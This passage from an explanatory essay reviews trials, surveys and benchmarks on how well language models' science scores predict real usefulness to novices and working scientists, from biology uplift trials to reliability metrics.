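Two randomised trials from 2026 tested people with little biology training on biology tasks, with and without language models. In the first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants took written tests on a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat the experts. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, much as in the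 medical trial.

The second trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt practical tasks in a laboratory, either with models or with only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The most notable difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

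The percentages for the core tasks represent four people who succeeded in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the team pooled the tasks, it estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a moderate benefit or a small harm, but it makes a fourfold gain like the one on the written tests unlikely.

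The two trials had different participants and tasks, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. It fits the idea that written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult, such as handling cells without contaminating them. A model's knowledge might help trained scientists more than it helped the novices, because they already have those skills, or less, because they might already know what the model would tell them.

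### What scientists say about the time they save

Surveys and usage records cover far more scientists than any trial. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain. Google and Google DeepMind ran the study with the research group MIT FutureTech. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

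That average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If a fifth of all the scientists had saved nothing, for example, the average for everyone would be about five and a half hours. The team also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

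Checking the output takes up a good part of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that, among the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. These shares give a rough estimate of C in the formula above, though they are based on the scientists' own reports.

The time saved may not speed up discovery. About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments. If a project is 40% desk work and 60% laboratory work, and AI doubles the speed of the desk work, the project still takes 0.4/2 + 0.6 = 80% of the original time. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would take 60% of the original time. A benchmark of desk work could therefore be a poor guide to the pace of research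 even if it predicts the hours saved at the desk very well.

#### OpenAI's study of academic users

For OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined a plan that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. Shan and Chatterji work for OpenAI, and Liao is a paid contractor there. To protect the scientists' privacy, a program sorted the messages by activity and nobody read them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand.

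Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages and writing another 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Closed-ended science benchmarks barely test these activities. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. These follow-ups are hard to interpret because a scientist may ask for changes to an answer that failed or to one that was worth improving.

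The team also surveyed 251 of the scientists. They estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI, a saving of about 47%, and that coding would have taken nearly three times as long. About 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI, as 许 reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026). Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted in the article, doubts the reported gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity.

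The study's most widely reported figure, that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery, is a forecast. As EconoTimes explains in *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated when it would arrive with AI. According to 许's summary of a *Nature* report, Liao considers it an open question how many of the ideas scientists get from AI end up in published papers.

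#### How far to trust the estimates

Neither study has a comparison group, so both depend on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken otherwise. A trial with software developers shows how wrong such estimates can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

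Those tools date from early 2025, and coding agents have improved enormously since. METR's later data suggested a real speed-up, but the estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Anyone planning a trial with scientists now faces the same problem, because a control group will be hard to recruit if nearly half of scientists use AI every day. The 2025 result shows that people can sincerely believe AI saves them time when it slows them down, though it doesn't mean that the scientists' savings are imaginary.

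Counting papers avoids relying on self-reports but has other problems. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and on a narrower range of topics, according to Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026). But the researchers chose whether to use AI, so those who were already productive may have adopted it more often. More papers also don't necessarily mean more results that hold up.

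The findings of a 2024 preprint that once seemed much stronger should not count as evidence either way. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the discovery of new materials at a large company. After an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

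### Benchmarks closer to laboratory practice

Some benchmark makers have tried to narrow the gap between scores and usefulness by testing models on scientists' actual work. This improves content validity, because the tasks better represent what scientists do.

#### Whole analyses from raw data

*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) describes a benchmark from Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for research. Each of its 20 tasks comes from a published study in computational biology. An AI agent receives the study's raw data, 67 gigabytes on average, with a research objective and a plan of the analyses to run. It must produce 4 to 14 outputs, such as a table of genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. A program compares each output with the published one, and the score is the share of outputs that the agent reproduced faithfully.

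OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the 13 models, 0.48. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 0.47 at less than half the cost. Across all the models, outputs that came directly from the raw data averaged 0.30, while those that needed three or more stages of analysis averaged 0.24.

That decline is surprisingly small. If an agent had a separate 30% chance of getting each of three stages right, only about 3% of the third-stage outputs would be correct. Successes must therefore cluster, partly because strong models pass at every stage while the weakest fail at all of them. This would make checking easier for a scientist, since a correct early output would suggest that the later ones are worth examining.

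An agent that scores 0.48 hasn't done half of a scientist's work, because in a new study the scientist has no published outputs to compare with and doesn't know which half is right. By the formula above, delegating an analysis with a 48% chance of success saves time only if asking and checking take less than 48% of the time needed to do it alone. The average attempt cost $43 and ran for 6.8 hours without supervision, so checking is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of computing.

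Two models with similar average scores can still score differently on individual tasks. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 differed by only 0.02 overall, but on one task about gene regulation in fruit flies they scored 0.50 and 0.25, respectively. A fly geneticist would have learned almost nothing from the overall scores about how the models compare on that task.

Koch acknowledges that the strict comparison can penalise valid work. Two sound methods can produce different tables, so the tasks have to specify which methods to use. This makes the grading fairer, but the model no longer has to decide how to analyse the data, which is a large part of a scientist's job. The published outputs may also contain errors, as other answer keys do.

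#### Readings from the laboratory bench

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw data from biology experiments. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from the charts and images in papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Scientists publish their clearest images, whereas a normal week in the laboratory includes failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

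The argument is sound and applies to the many benchmarks built from published figures. But a benchmark that uses raw data still tests only whether the model interprets an experiment correctly. To find out whether laboratories that use the model waste fewer samples or repeat fewer experiments, the benchmark's makers would need to follow those laboratories.

#### Choosing the next experiment

After interpreting one experiment, scientists must choose the next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested agents on this choice with 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. For each one, the agent received the records that existed at the time of the decision and had to commit to a next step. They graded its proposal on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

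The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. When the team gave them one-sentence hints, their answers showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A scientist who already suspects where the problem lies could give such a hint, so the agents may be much more useful to an experienced biologist than the score implies. They would be less useful to a beginner.

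The laboratory's decision is also an imperfect reference answer. Another experiment might have been just as good, and the record doesn't show how it would have turned out. The team reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, which lowers the scores just as the filters for other difficult benchmarks do.

### What an average hides

A scientist who relies on a model for routine readings needs it to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures this kind of reliability with questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, and the team ran each question six times on 18 models.

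The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed. The stricter score is the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct:

chance that all four are correct = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct attempts and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83% but a strict score of 5/15, or 33%. To pass a whole family, the model must get all 16 answers right, four on each of the four questions.

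The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the family test. Among all 18 models, the lowest family score was below 20%, even though every model could solve at least 98% of the families some of the time.

The 85.8% is higher than you would expect from the ordinary scores. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The best models' failures must therefore be concentrated in particular questions. This helps users, who can learn to avoid a task on which a model regularly fails but can't prepare for random mistakes.

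For the models tested, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The benchmark contains no specialised science, but its visual tasks include counting objects and reading charts. A biologist who wants a model to count colonies on a plate would need to test it on many similar plates, because a high average score on reasoning questions is weak evidence of this skill.

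Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the models are probably more reliable on ordinary easy questions. A single person got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' average, and nobody asked the same people to answer repeatedly. A tired researcher might well fail the 16-answer test more often than a model. Still, the difference between 97% and 86% matters to anyone planning an automated analysis in which one misreading would spoil the final result.

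### When scores are too high or too low

A benchmark score overstates a model's usefulness when the test supplies something that users must provide themselves in practice. In the medical trial, the test supplied a complete description of the symptoms. A written test also did not require the manual skill that the novices needed in the laboratory. An average over single attempts overstates a model's usefulness for work that needs many correct steps in a row.

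Scores understate a model's usefulness when the user can supply what the model lacks or correct what it gets wrong. The one-sentence hints in LabBench are an example of supplying what the model lacks. An answer on LifeSciBench may fail the task because of one bad calculation, even though a scientist could correct it in minutes and keep the sound steps. Faulty answer keys also make scores understate usefulness. The Yale-led audit of physics benchmarks began because physicists found models helpful with open problems despite the models' low scores.

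Scientists' choices give some indirect evidence of which tasks models are good for. Anthropic analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude for *AI for scientific discovery* (2026). According to Business Science Daily's article of the same name, scientists used the model most where it already performed well, and less on the problems they considered hardest. A measure of ability can therefore help predict where scientists will use a model. It predicts the benefit less well, since a little help with a very hard problem could be worth more than a lot of help with routine writing.

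The studies have measured some of the links between a score and a better research result, but usually one link at a time:

| Link | Evidence | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy | Trials with medical cases | Randomised |
| Access to a model and success in the laboratory | Trial with 153 novices | Randomised |
| Model's ability and how much scientists use it | Claude research sessions | None |
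| Use of AI and time saved by scientists | Surveys by Google and OpenAI | None |
| Use of AI and number of papers | Publication study | Non-users, not randomised |

None of these studies tested whether models with higher science scores help working scientists more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning scientists to different models, ranking the models by the time scientists take and the errors in their finished work, and comparing that ranking with the benchmark's. The trial would need at least about five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those match the benchmark's ranking or differ from it by one swap of neighbouring models, so a match that close would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The trial would also need enough scientists per model to establish the ranking, and it would have to finish before newer models replaced all five.
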